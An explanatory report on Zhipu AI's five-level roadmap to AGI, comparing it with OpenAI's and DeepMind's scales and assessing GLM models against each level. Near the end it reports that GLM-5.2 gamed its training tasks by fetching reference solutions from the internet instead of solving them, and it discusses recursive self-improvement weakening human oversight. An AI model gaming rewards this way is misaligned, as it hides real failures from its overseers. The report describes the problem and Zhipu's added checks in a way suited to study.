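# Zhipu AI's five-level roadmap to AGI and superintelligence

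## What are Zhipu's five levels, and who set them out?

Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing artificial intelligence company that builds the GLM large language models. These are programs that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. In late 2024 the company began to describe progress in AI in five levels, L1 to L5: language, solving complex problems, using tools, self-learning, and going beyond humans to investigate the laws of science. The levels are recorded in talks, slides and press reports, so working out who proposed them, when, and in which words takes some piecing together.

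The company presents the levels as a road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly exceeds people across most of those tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by acting on software or devices, whereas a chatbot only answers. Definitions of AGI differ, but Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* gives a common one, which is AI that reaches average human performance across a wide range of abilities. Anyone who accepts such a test can work backward from it to a technical roadmap, and the five levels are roughly an attempt to do that.

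Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2019, according to Liu's *Zhipu delivers the latest results of AI Agent* (2024). Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is its founder and chief scientist, and held that title when the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026). Zhang Peng is chief executive. Zhang Fan was chief operating officer in 2024. He has a background in algorithm engineering and AI products and had worked at the internet companies Tencent and Sogou, according to TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025).

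### The 2024 version, level by level

The fullest account of the levels comes from a talk Zhang Fan gave at MEET 2025, a conference held by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in December 2024. QbitAI (2024) published a transcript, edited for readability, which survives in a forum repost of 28 December. In the transcript, Zhang Fan says that OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo had come out in the last couple of days, which dates the talk to about 10 or 11 December. He notes that OpenAI had already published a set of levels, then introduces these as Zhipu's own understanding.

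L1 is language. Zhang Fan says Zhipu has done very well at this level and that its models can basically pass the Turing test, in which a person converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a human.

L2 is solving complex problems. His example is o1, the OpenAI model of September 2024 that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. He describes the change as a move from the brain's "System 1" to its "System 2", terms from cognitive psychology for quick, automatic association and slow, deliberate reasoning. Tang had already used the terms in *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the age of large models"), a slide deck with material up to 2023. It illustrates them with a trivia question about who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. System 1 brings up two places of that name, a diner and a jazz club, and then two films shot at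 the diner, *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*. System 2 is needed to check each film against the date in the question before settling on *Old School* and its director, Todd Phillips.

L3 is the use of tools, which Zhang Fan describes in two stages. In the first, function calling, the model turns a request into a structured call to another program, such as a weather service, and uses the returned data in its answer. This requires a purpose-built interface. In the second, an agent operates the screen of a phone, a computer or even a car as a person would, and reads the information it needs from the screen. AutoGLM, the phone agent that Zhipu had launched that October, belongs to the second stage.

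L4 is self-learning, meaning the model keeps improving without relying on people to label its training data. Zhang Fan says Zhipu is trying to reach this level with two projects, GLM-zero and GLM-OS.

L5 goes beyond humans. Zhang Fan admits that it isn't very clearly defined yet, but he describes the direction as AI that can investigate the laws of science, the origin of the world and other ultimate questions.

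The five levels mix different kinds of things. Language, problem-solving and tool use are abilities that a user could test in an afternoon, self-learning is a way of training a model, and L5 is an achievement. Zhang Fan doesn't say which level counts as AGI. He mentions superintelligence while explaining L4, so human-level ability seems to fall around there, which would put the top level of his roadmap to AGI beyond AGI.

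### The labelling argument behind L4

Zhang Fan gives an argument only for L4. He compares human intelligence to a horizontal line and machine intelligence to a curve rising toward it. The curve rises because people label data, showing the model right answers and marking its wrong ones. He asks how people should label data once the curve reaches the line, and where the model will then get more knowledge.

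If lawyers train a model to translate contracts by supplying sample translations and correcting its mistakes, each round of correction brings it closer to their standard. Once it is as good as the best of them, marking an answer "correct" adds nothing, since the model would have produced the same answer anyway. If it finds a better translation that no lawyer had thought of, they may mark it as an error, and the next round of training will remove the improvement, so the lawyers' skill limits the model's.

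As a general claim, this is too strong. People can often judge work they could not have produced, as readers do when they choose between novelists. Some tasks can also be checked without a labeller. For example, a chess game has a winner, and a computer program passes or fails its tests. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and surpassed every human player. The name GLM-zero presumably alludes to it. The argument is strongest for work that has no automatic check and that experts find hard to judge, which includes much of law, medicine and policy.

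Some months earlier, Tang's *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* (2024) had sketched what self-learning might consist of. It lists three ingredients of GLM-zero: self-instruct, in which a model writes its own practice tasks and answers, then self-reflection and self-criticism, in which it reviews what it has produced. These are headings on a slide, and they do not explain how a model that marks its own work would avoid reinforcing its own mistakes.

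Zhang Fan moves directly from the labelling problem to superalignment, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. He doesn't explain the connection, but people use labels both to teach a model and to catch its errors. Lawyers who can no longer improve the contract model may also miss a clause that it has mistranslated or slanted. Self-learning would let the model keep improving, but it would probably make errors harder to catch, because fewer people would be looking at each step. Tang had presented the two topics together before. In *GLM*, a second deck from 2024, Tang (2024) listed superalignment research among the tasks on the road to AGI, as the way to solve the safety problem of superintelligence.

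### Where the levels came from

Several of the ideas are older than the list. Tang's slide decks refer to what Tang calls a five-year plan, dating from 2019. Its diagram shows a System 1 of large pre-trained models that serve as a memory of knowledge, and a System 2 that reasons, makes decisions, detects errors and feeds the results back. It has no levels. The diagram includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, models from 2022 and 2023, so it was drawn after the plan and is weak evidence of what anyone wrote down in 2019. It is still decent evidence that Tang had long thought in terms of two systems and feedback.

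The same deck holds something much closer to a ladder, a plan for the following ten years:

- Within one year Zhipu's technology should draw level with OpenAI's, and AI should master language.
- Within three years AI should use tools. Research on models that handle images as well as text belongs to this stage.
- Within five years AI should collaborate with people, with the ability to reflect and make decisions, and with a body in the physical world.
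- Within ten years comes AGI: machines that discover scientific laws and innovate on their own, with a rudimentary consciousness.

The five-level roadmap includes language, tools and the discovery of scientific laws as L1, L3 and L5, in the same order as the earlier deck. It leaves out the deck's deadlines and consciousness. The deck has no separate stage for complex problem-solving, perhaps because it predates o1 by about a year.

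Tang's next known statement is a keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. ICLR's *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* dates the keynote to 9 May 2024. His slides return to the 2019 plan, introduce GLM-zero, and compare AGI with ASI. They also show a progression from a text chatbot to a multimodal chatbot, then to a virtual assistant that operates screens, then to a robot that serves as a real-world assistant, with "AGI?" at the far end.

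The second 2024 deck is the most informative. It is undated, but its latest dated item is from July 2024 and it mentions neither o1 nor AutoGLM, so Tang probably made it before the autumn. One slide has a picture under the heading "AGI grading", but it is unconfirmed whether the picture showed Zhipu's own levels or OpenAI's. Near the end, Tang makes two forecasts, each with a horizon of five to twenty years. The first, marked 2019, is that AI will pass human level on any cognitive problem that a computational model can describe. The second, marked 2023, is that AI will teach itself, upgrade "from GPT to GPT-zero", surpass humans across the board and become superintelligent. The second forecast ends with the laws of science, the origin of the world and other ultimate questions. Zhang Fan later used the same Chinese words for L5, but without Tang's closing question mark.

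So L4 and L5 both come from one sentence by Tang, in which self-learning was the means and superhuman science was the possible result. This partly explains why the top levels of the scale read differently from the bottom ones.

Zhang Peng, who led the company's publicity that autumn, is the other person who might have announced the levels first, but the evidence is thin. Zhipu launched AutoGLM on 25 October 2024 together with a speech model, GLM-4-Voice. Futu's *Precision sniper Apple this China unicorn launches AI assistant* quotes the company calling the speech model its latest step towards AGI, but doesn't list any levels. On 29 November Zhang Peng presented an improved AutoGLM and an agent for personal computers. Liu reports that he described agents as the prototype of a new kind of operating system, but doesn't mention five levels. Press reports leave things out, so he may well have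 shown the list on a slide at either event, but this is unconfirmed. Zhang Fan's talk is the earliest dated statement of all five levels that can be confirmed, and Tang is the most likely author of the ideas in the top levels.

Multimodal ability (handling images, sound and video as well as text) has no level of its own in Zhang Fan's talk. He compares the text model to a brain, the multimodal model to eyes and the agent to hands. In Tang's slides, adding modalities is the second step of the May progression, and the later deck shows Zhipu's models advancing from language to multimodality to tools on the slide just before "AGI grading". Neither sequence has level numbers. No confirmed version puts multimodal ability at L2, although a listener who counted Tang's steps could easily have thought that one did.

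### Restatements in 2025

In May 2025 Zhang Fan discussed the levels again at BEYOND Expo, a technology fair. TechNode reported that he pointed to OpenAI's five levels, which run from basic dialogue to collective intelligence, as a clear framework that Zhipu aligns with. Collective intelligence, in which many systems work together as an organisation, differs from the L5 he had described in December, which was closer to a scientist. Either he or the reporter may have simplified the levels for a general audience, but this can't be determined from a paraphrase.

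Zhipu restated its roadmap around the launch of AutoGLM 2.0 in August 2025. This version starts with pre-trained models, whereas the 2024 version started with language. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, before people correct its behaviour. Tang's 2023 deck compares it to reading books, supervised tuning to schooling, and training on human feedback to learning to fit into society. L1 therefore changed from something a user could observe to a stage in building the model. The speaker and the exact wording of the other four levels remain unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether those levels changed in the same way.

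Zhipu has not always used the levels to describe its goals or products. At the release of the GLM-4.6 model in September 2025, Zhang Peng said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to assign a date. Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025) reports him saying that reaching human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while still falling far short in many. Before its stock market listing, the company sorted its products for investors by three human faculties (deep thinking, cognition and tool use) without assigning them level numbers.

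| Version | Lowest step | Steps between | Highest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year plan, Tang, about 2023 | Language | Tools; collaboration with people | AGI that discovers scientific laws |
| Conference keynote, Tang, 9 May 2024 | Text chatbot | More modalities; screen-operating assistant; robot assistant | "AGI?" |
| The 2024 version, Zhang Fan in QbitAI, December 2024 | Language | Complex problems; tools; self-learning | Beyond human: laws of science, origin of the world |
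| Alignment with OpenAI's levels, Zhang Fan in TechNode, May 2025 | Basic dialogue | Not itemised | Collective intelligence |
| The 2025 version, August 2025, speaker unconfirmed | Pre-trained models | Wording unconfirmed | Wording unconfirmed |

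## How do the levels compare with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Zhang Fan introduced Zhipu's levels in December 2024 as the company's own understanding of OpenAI's existing scale. OpenAI's leaders had shown that scale to staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made it public two days later. The short definitions below come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated. The added details are from Bloomberg's report.

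- Level 1, Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
- Level 2, Reasoners: human-level problem-solving. The standard is a person with a doctorate, working on basic problems without any tools.
- Level 3, Agents: systems that can take actions. They can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
- Level 4, Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
- Level 5, Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

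OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They regarded the list as a draft and expected to adjust it after hearing from employees, investors and the board. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes a 23 July post on X that also described the levels as a work in progress.

In May 2025, Zhang Fan said that Zhipu aligned with OpenAI's roadmap, a closer relationship than he had described in December. TechNode dated OpenAI's roadmap to 2023, a year too early. Zhang Fan or the reporter may have confused it with the levels Google DeepMind published in November 2023. The two are easy to confuse because both have five steps above zero, but DeepMind based its levels on a different principle.

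### DeepMind's two axes

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. One is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than the processes behind them. The paper classifies systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality separates systems built for a narrow task from those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

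A general system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold on most tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 the researchers judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. That rating applies to models that their makers have long since replaced.

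Autonomy has a separate scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts entirely on its own. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose the level, and even a very capable system may be best used as a consultant.

DeepMind has since added to this scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The results would show what share of these adults a system beats on each faculty. The 2023 levels compared systems with people skilled at the task, so the new standard is easier in specialised subjects. A system that matches the median adult in the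 sample could therefore still fall short of the 2023 "Competent" level.

The other addition is a much higher bar for superintelligence, set in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). In the 2023 grid, a system had to outperform every individual. It must now reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The paper uses AGI to mean median human level on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with "Competent AGI".

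### Matching the levels

The table aligns the schemes by level number. The DeepMind wording comes from the September 2025 version of the paper, which replaced the original "Virtuoso" with "Exceptional".

| Level | Zhipu, the 2024 version | OpenAI | DeepMind: performance | DeepMind: autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | No AI | No AI |
| 1 | Language | Chatbots | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Tool |
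| 2 | Complex problems | Reasoners | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant |
| 3 | Tools | Agents | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator |
| 4 | Self-learning | Innovators | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Expert |
| 5 | Beyond human | Organizations | Superhuman: outperforms everyone | Agent |

Zhipu's L1 to L3 are similar to OpenAI's first three levels, but their entry requirements are looser. OpenAI states a human standard for its level 2, while Zhang Fan only pointed to o1 for Zhipu's. A model that looks up the weather through another program already uses tools in Zhipu's sense, but it falls far short of OpenAI's level 3, which involves acting on someone's behalf for several days.

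The two scales differ at the fourth level, which is self-learning for Zhipu and invention for OpenAI. Zhipu's L5, which concerns laws of science, is closer to OpenAI's level 4 than to its level 5. L5 is more demanding, though, because an AI could "aid in invention" as a capable assistant without going beyond human scientists. A claim to have reached "level 4" would therefore concern a company's training method on Zhipu's scale and its model's usefulness to inventors on OpenAI's.

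A model could plausibly show L5 abilities on Zhipu's scale without having met L4, as recent mathematics illustrates. An updated text of *From AGI to ASI* lists work produced by AI, including candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. It also lists a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such work comfortably meets the wording of OpenAI's level 4. It also looks like a step toward Zhipu's L5, at least if mathematics counts among its "ultimate questions". But it doesn't show whether the models learned without human labels, as L4 requires.

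OpenAI's level 5 has no counterpart in Zhipu's 2024 version. It is closest to DeepMind's new threshold for superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues compare in size to a large corporation or an entire research field. Zhipu has since taken up the idea outside its levels. According to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move three mountains"), Tang named teams of agents that work together like a company as one of four research priorities in a July 2026 letter to staff. Full self-training was another, and Tang presented the two as parallel lines of work, ranking neither above the other.

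Neither OpenAI's list nor Zhipu's marks the level at which AGI arrives. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would place it at level 4, level 5 or some level 6, and noted that the answer mattered commercially. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft at the time licensed only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The list still hadn't settled the question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. DeepMind's grid avoids this problem by applying the term AGI to every general level from Emerging to Exceptional, which makes it more useful to ask which grade of AGI someone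 means.

### What a model can do and how it learned to do it

More fundamentally, DeepMind's performance ratings depend on how well a model does a task, while Zhipu's L4 depends on how the model learned to do it. Suppose two models translate contracts equally well, but lawyers trained one by correcting its drafts, while the other improved by practising and checking its own work. DeepMind would give both the same performance rating, but only the second could qualify for L4 on Zhipu's scale.

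DeepMind treats learning as one more ability to test. An examiner could give a system an unfamiliar programming language and a manual, then measure how well it writes programs a week later. Burnell and colleagues say that a robust system should keep what it learns over time, which many current systems do only during training. This partly overlaps with Zhipu's L4, but a system that learns quickly from a human teacher would do well on DeepMind's test while still depending on people, which L4 is meant to end.

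Genewein and colleagues discuss AI that improves AI as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are making AGI systems larger, finding new technical approaches, and combining many agents into a collective. Self-improvement is therefore optional in their account, whereas Zhipu's roadmap makes it a required step. The only support for that requirement is Zhang Fan's labelling argument, which doesn't hold for every kind of work, so DeepMind's arrangement seems the safer assumption.

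However, other scales besides Zhipu's also include self-learning. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) draws on DeepMind's six principles but reserves its top level for a system that can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) places self-improvement two levels below full AGI and gives it a numerical test. The system's capability per unit of resources must keep rising for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, with a record of its changes that an auditor can inspect. So a level can be defined by how a system learns and still have a measurable threshold. The scales place self-improvement at different levels, which suggests that the technology doesn't determine the order Zhipu chose.

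Zhang Peng's 2026 account of AGI does not fit easily with his company's L4. In an interview with Geopolitechs, he compared definitions of AGI with Turing's approach, which judges a machine's intelligence by its observable behaviour. He described the common view of AGI as average human ability across many skills, which is very close to DeepMind's "Competent AGI". He presented this as one of several views and said that Zhipu has its own definition.

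The behavioural definition of AGI is compatible with the levels if the definition sets the goal and the levels describe a route worked out backward from it. The two can conflict when someone uses the levels to measure progress. A model that matched the average person at everything, but learned entirely from human labels, would be AGI by the behavioural definition and yet remain at L3. A weak model that taught itself could qualify as L4 while falling well short of AGI.

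### One order of bubble tea

One product, AutoGLM 2.0, makes the differences easier to see. *China's Zhipu Unveils World's First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants* (Xu, 2025) describes it handling a spoken request for 20 bubble teas from the nearest shop, with a discount coupon. The agent gets past the advertisements, selects the drinks, sets the quantity and applies the coupon, then stops at the payment screen for the user to confirm.

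The agent that orders tea is at L3 on Zhipu's scale because it operates a screen as a person would. It also meets OpenAI's short definition of level 3, systems that can take actions, but not Bloomberg's fuller description, because ordering tea takes minutes and OpenAI's agents are supposed to work for days. Ordering tea also doesn't demonstrate the doctorate-level problem-solving expected at level 2, so if OpenAI's levels are cumulative, the agent hasn't been shown to reach even that level.

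Placing the agent on DeepMind's performance scale requires knowing how often it gets the order right, which the example doesn't include. If it were as reliable as a typical adult who orders by phone, it would be Competent at a narrow task. If it beat 99 percent of them, it would be Exceptional. Being able to use dozens of apps makes it broader, but most cognitive work lies outside those apps. For autonomy, the best fit is probably level 2, a consultant, because the agent does a substantial part of the work but only when a person calls on it. Zhipu and OpenAI would both call this product an agent, but DeepMind reserves that word for autonomy level 5.

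Different changes to the agent would also affect its place on different scales. If Zhipu removed the confirmation button, the agent's autonomy would rise, but its place on the other scales would stay the same. If engineers halved its error rate, only its DeepMind performance rating could change. If the agent began improving from its own failed orders without anyone labelling them, Zhipu could claim progress toward L4 before customers noticed any difference.

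### Simple ladders and measured thresholds

One advantage of a ladder like Zhipu's or OpenAI's is that it gives researchers something to build next, whereas a percentile gives them a target without any indication of how to reach it. A ladder is also easy to explain to employees and investors, both of whom OpenAI had in mind. And L4 draws attention to the possibility that people are losing their part in correcting the model, which a performance score could miss. Morris and colleagues leave some room for measuring processes as well as performance, noting that better tools for examining the inside of models may one day make this possible.

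The weakness of company-defined levels is that the company can decide when it has reached one. Axios warned that companies might just be moving their "hand-waving" from one set of words to another, since "human-level problem solving" is about as hard to define as AGI. Thresholds would let outsiders compare companies and catch false claims, but only once the tests exist. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open what share of tasks a system must pass. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the available tests, including those for learning, the ability closest to L4.

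The simple ladder is probably good enough for planning research, but not for a public claim that a model has reached a level. Zhipu could add a threshold to L4. For example, it could let a model train for a month without new human labels, then compare its scores before and after on tasks that neither the model nor its developers had seen.

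## How far has Zhipu climbed, and can anyone check?

No known version of Zhipu's roadmap sets a threshold for reaching any level, so placing its models is partly a matter of judgment. On a reasonable reading, they have passed L1 and L2, covered most of L3 and shown some early L4 abilities. No known GLM result looks like L5.

Zhipu's own assessment of its position is similar. On 31 August 2026, at the results meeting where Tang answered analysts' questions, the company's chairman, Liu Debing, divided progress into chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and autonomous AI that improves itself. Co-work means output good enough for a professional to review. In its results announcement, Zhipu said it was moving from coding to agents and co-work, which is roughly L3 on the older scale.

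### Language and complex problems

Zhang Fan's evidence for L1 was that Zhipu's models could basically pass the Turing test, but no known published trial backs this up. The closest available evidence is from LMArena, a website that ranks models by human judgements of their answers. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report on its February 2026 model of the same name, the model was the top open model for text there and about level overall with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An open model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. GLM-5's LMArena results seem good enough for L1.

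For L2, the only standard Zhang Fan offered was OpenAI's o1. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026, comfortably exceeds that standard, scoring 91.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which o1 scored in the high seventies in 2024. It compares less well with models of its own date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks it behind Gemini 3.7 Flash on those questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 42.3 percent, behind older Grok and Claude Opus models. Its accuracy on a test of factual knowledge was 34 percent, well below that of other top models.

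Its overall score is much closer to the leaders' scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into its Intelligence Index. The firm's *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives the model 60 points, eighth among 181 models in a similar price range. The median for that group is 35.

| Model | Benchmarks in the index | GLM score | Best rival score reported alongside it |
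| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 51 | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4) |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 51 | 56 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 60 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) |

The gap shrank from six points to three, but Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at its release and 53 on the later version, on which GLM-5.3 scored 60. The index also combines science questions with agent tasks, so its scores can't distinguish L2 from L3. The August comparison is already out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Zhipu released GLM-5.4, with vision and stronger coding, in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

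### Tools

Zhipu has an agent, AutoGLM, that operates phones and web browsers, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT. It runs on cloud computers that the user can take over at any time, and the user must step in for logins, payments and decisions such as whether to publish a blog post. The Index's researchers rated the user as an "approver", someone the agent consults only when it can't get past an obstacle, but they based this on a demonstration video. They found no evaluation of risks and no outside testing, so it is hard to establish how often AutoGLM gets things right.

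The evidence from the GLM-5 series is better, though most of it concerns software. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GLM-5 finished with $4,432, the most of any open model. GLM-5.1 could work on a single task for up to eight hours. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* explains that the model plans, acts, evaluates the result and changes its approach if necessary, sometimes making thousands of calls to other programs. In Zhipu's own tests, it solved 58.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, against 57.7 percent for GPT-5.4.

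Eight hours is a measure of persistence, and a model can persist for eight hours and still fail. The launch scores for GLM-5.3 are more useful here because Zhipu ran it and GLM-5.2 on the same tests. IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026) ("Zhipu officially releases GLM-5.3") gives these results:

- On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests complex work in a computer's command line, the score rose from 4.6 to 28.3.
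- On DeepSWE v1.1, which tests long software projects, it rose from 46.2 to 66.9.
- On Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks across several tools, it rose from 23.8 to 28.5.

These are large gains, given that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor and all the improvement came from later training. It still fails most of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

Some evidence comes from real work too. Tang told analysts that since GLM-5.2, Zhipu and several Chinese security teams had found 2,436 separate vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. He did not say how much of this the models did alone. Outside software, Artificial Analysis tested agents on writing business documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came third, well behind Claude Fable 5 and somewhat behind Claude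 Opus 4.8.

By Zhang Fan's definition, Zhipu passed L3 long ago. But an eight-hour run falls short of the several days in OpenAI's fuller description of its level 3.

### Self-learning

In December 2024, Zhang Fan described GLM-Zero as work toward L4. Later that month Zhipu released GLM-Zero-Preview, a reasoning model for mathematics, logic and code, but its capabilities placed it at L2, alongside o1.

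The L4 label had some basis, though, because Zhipu trained GLM-Zero with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a reward for success steers it toward better attempts. If a program can check the final answer, nobody has to mark each step, but people still have to choose the problems and make sure the check is sound. GLM-Zero therefore has L2 abilities and a training method that is partway to L4.

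The most detailed recent case is GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3 that handles images as well as text. Zhipu deployed it on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and Tang described the work in a post on 17 September 2026. Memory was tight, connections between chips were slow, some basic software didn't exist, and engineers often had to guess at what the documentation left out.

爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) ("Zhipu's first RSI result: using GLM to build GLM on 100,000 Chinese chips") reports that Zhipu took two weeks to get from the model's first run on these chips to carrying all its production traffic. Throughput, the amount of work the system completes in a given time, rose 3.2 times. An agent running on GLM-5.3 did part of the tuning, including three repairs:

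- The system splits a long text across several chips and then merges the results. Small rounding errors built up with each merge and distorted the output. The agent compared different ways of running the calculation and traced the fault to the merging step. Flash Linear Attention, a public code library, has since accepted the fix.
- Moving stored data between chips added more than 30 percent to the running time in some cases, because a lock in the Python code stopped the transfer from overlapping with other work. The agent followed the program from Python into C++, found the lock and cut the overhead to below 1 percent.
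- One routine did the same calculation four times. The agent reorganised it, using patterns it had picked up from existing public code, and made it 1.71 times as fast.

Engineers set the goals, built the agent's testing environment and reviewed every high-risk change. The testing environment seems to have mattered most. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"), Tang said the agent got stuck because it couldn't tell why a result had become worse, and rarely because it couldn't write the code. A report that throughput had dropped by 20 percent didn't show which part was at fault, and each full test took hours. So the engineers gave the agent quick, narrow checks that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions.

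In one report of his post, Tang credits the agent with most of the work, while 爱范儿 says it helped with the analysis and made some of the code changes. The 3.2-fold gain should also be discounted somewhat, because it was measured against a first attempt on unfamiliar chips, which was probably slow, and the final cost per token (a word or piece of a word) only came close to that of mainstream Nvidia systems. Zhipu also didn't report how quickly the same engineers would have managed without the agent. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do skilled engineering, but weaker evidence about L4, because a model doesn't learn anything by being made to run faster.

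Tang described the case as the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI that then does the same again. He said Zhipu was still far from full RSI because people were defining the goals, building the feedback and reviewing the risky changes. 钛媒体's *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？* ("RSI is here: is AGI still far off?") describes a scale by Guo Quanwei, chief technology officer of the start-up StartLux. A system reaches its top level only if each improvement also makes the AI better at improving AI. As far as the reports show, Zhipu's case did not meet that condition either, because GLM-5.3 was the same model at the end of the two weeks as at the start.

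虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) ("RSI becomes AI's new buzzword") uses another L1 to L5 scale, which covers only self-improvement, and places most current work at L2 and L3. L2 covers systems that look for their own ways to improve, and L3 covers systems that decide what experience to gather. Zhipu's agent probably fits L2. A company could therefore truthfully announce "L2" on this scale while working on L4 of Zhipu's.

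Zhipu's training of GLM-5.3 is closer to what L4 means. The company needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it had agents build them and, for some tasks, the reward signals too. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Zhipu counted the grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. This replaces a lot of human marking, but testing the grader still requires a correct solution.

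It also works best where results are easy to check. Tang gave this as the reason for concentrating on code, where tests can show whether a program runs or a bug is fixed. Zhang Fan's labelling argument was already weakest for this kind of work, so progress on code doesn't show that Zhipu can do without human judgement in law or medicine.

Zhipu plans to go further with its next generation, GLM-6.0. In what it calls "fully self-training", models would produce their own training data, build their own environments and help improve the systems they run on. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early look at GLM-6.0") quotes the company's definition, under which the data would no longer depend entirely on human labels and people would still do spot checks. A strict reader could therefore say that L4 would remain incomplete even if the plan works.

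In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reported that Tang considered RSI a critical path to AGI but warned of its limits and of new risks for human oversight. Zhipu has already encountered a small version of this problem. During training, GLM-5.2 took shortcuts more often than GLM-5.1, for example by fetching reference solutions from the internet instead of solving the task. Zhipu added a filter to flag suspicious actions and a second model to judge them. If a model that took such shortcuts built the tests for its successor, the tests might reward the same shortcuts, and people would have fewer chances to notice.

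### Mathematics and the order of the levels

If a model can do L5 work without having met L4, the order of the levels is doubtful. Evidence comes from Zhipu's rival OpenAI, which released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version that a computer can check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse*, published that month. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for years. It concerns problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for an approximate one. For many of these, the proof implies that beating the standard approximations even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

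This is L5 work if "beyond human" means doing what human experts had tried and failed to do. L4 still looks unfinished even at the leading laboratories, at least if it means development without people. 钛媒体 cites Anthropic figures for August 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models were doing most of the work from start to finish, under human supervision, in about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. None of that work had reached the next stage, where people are no longer involved.

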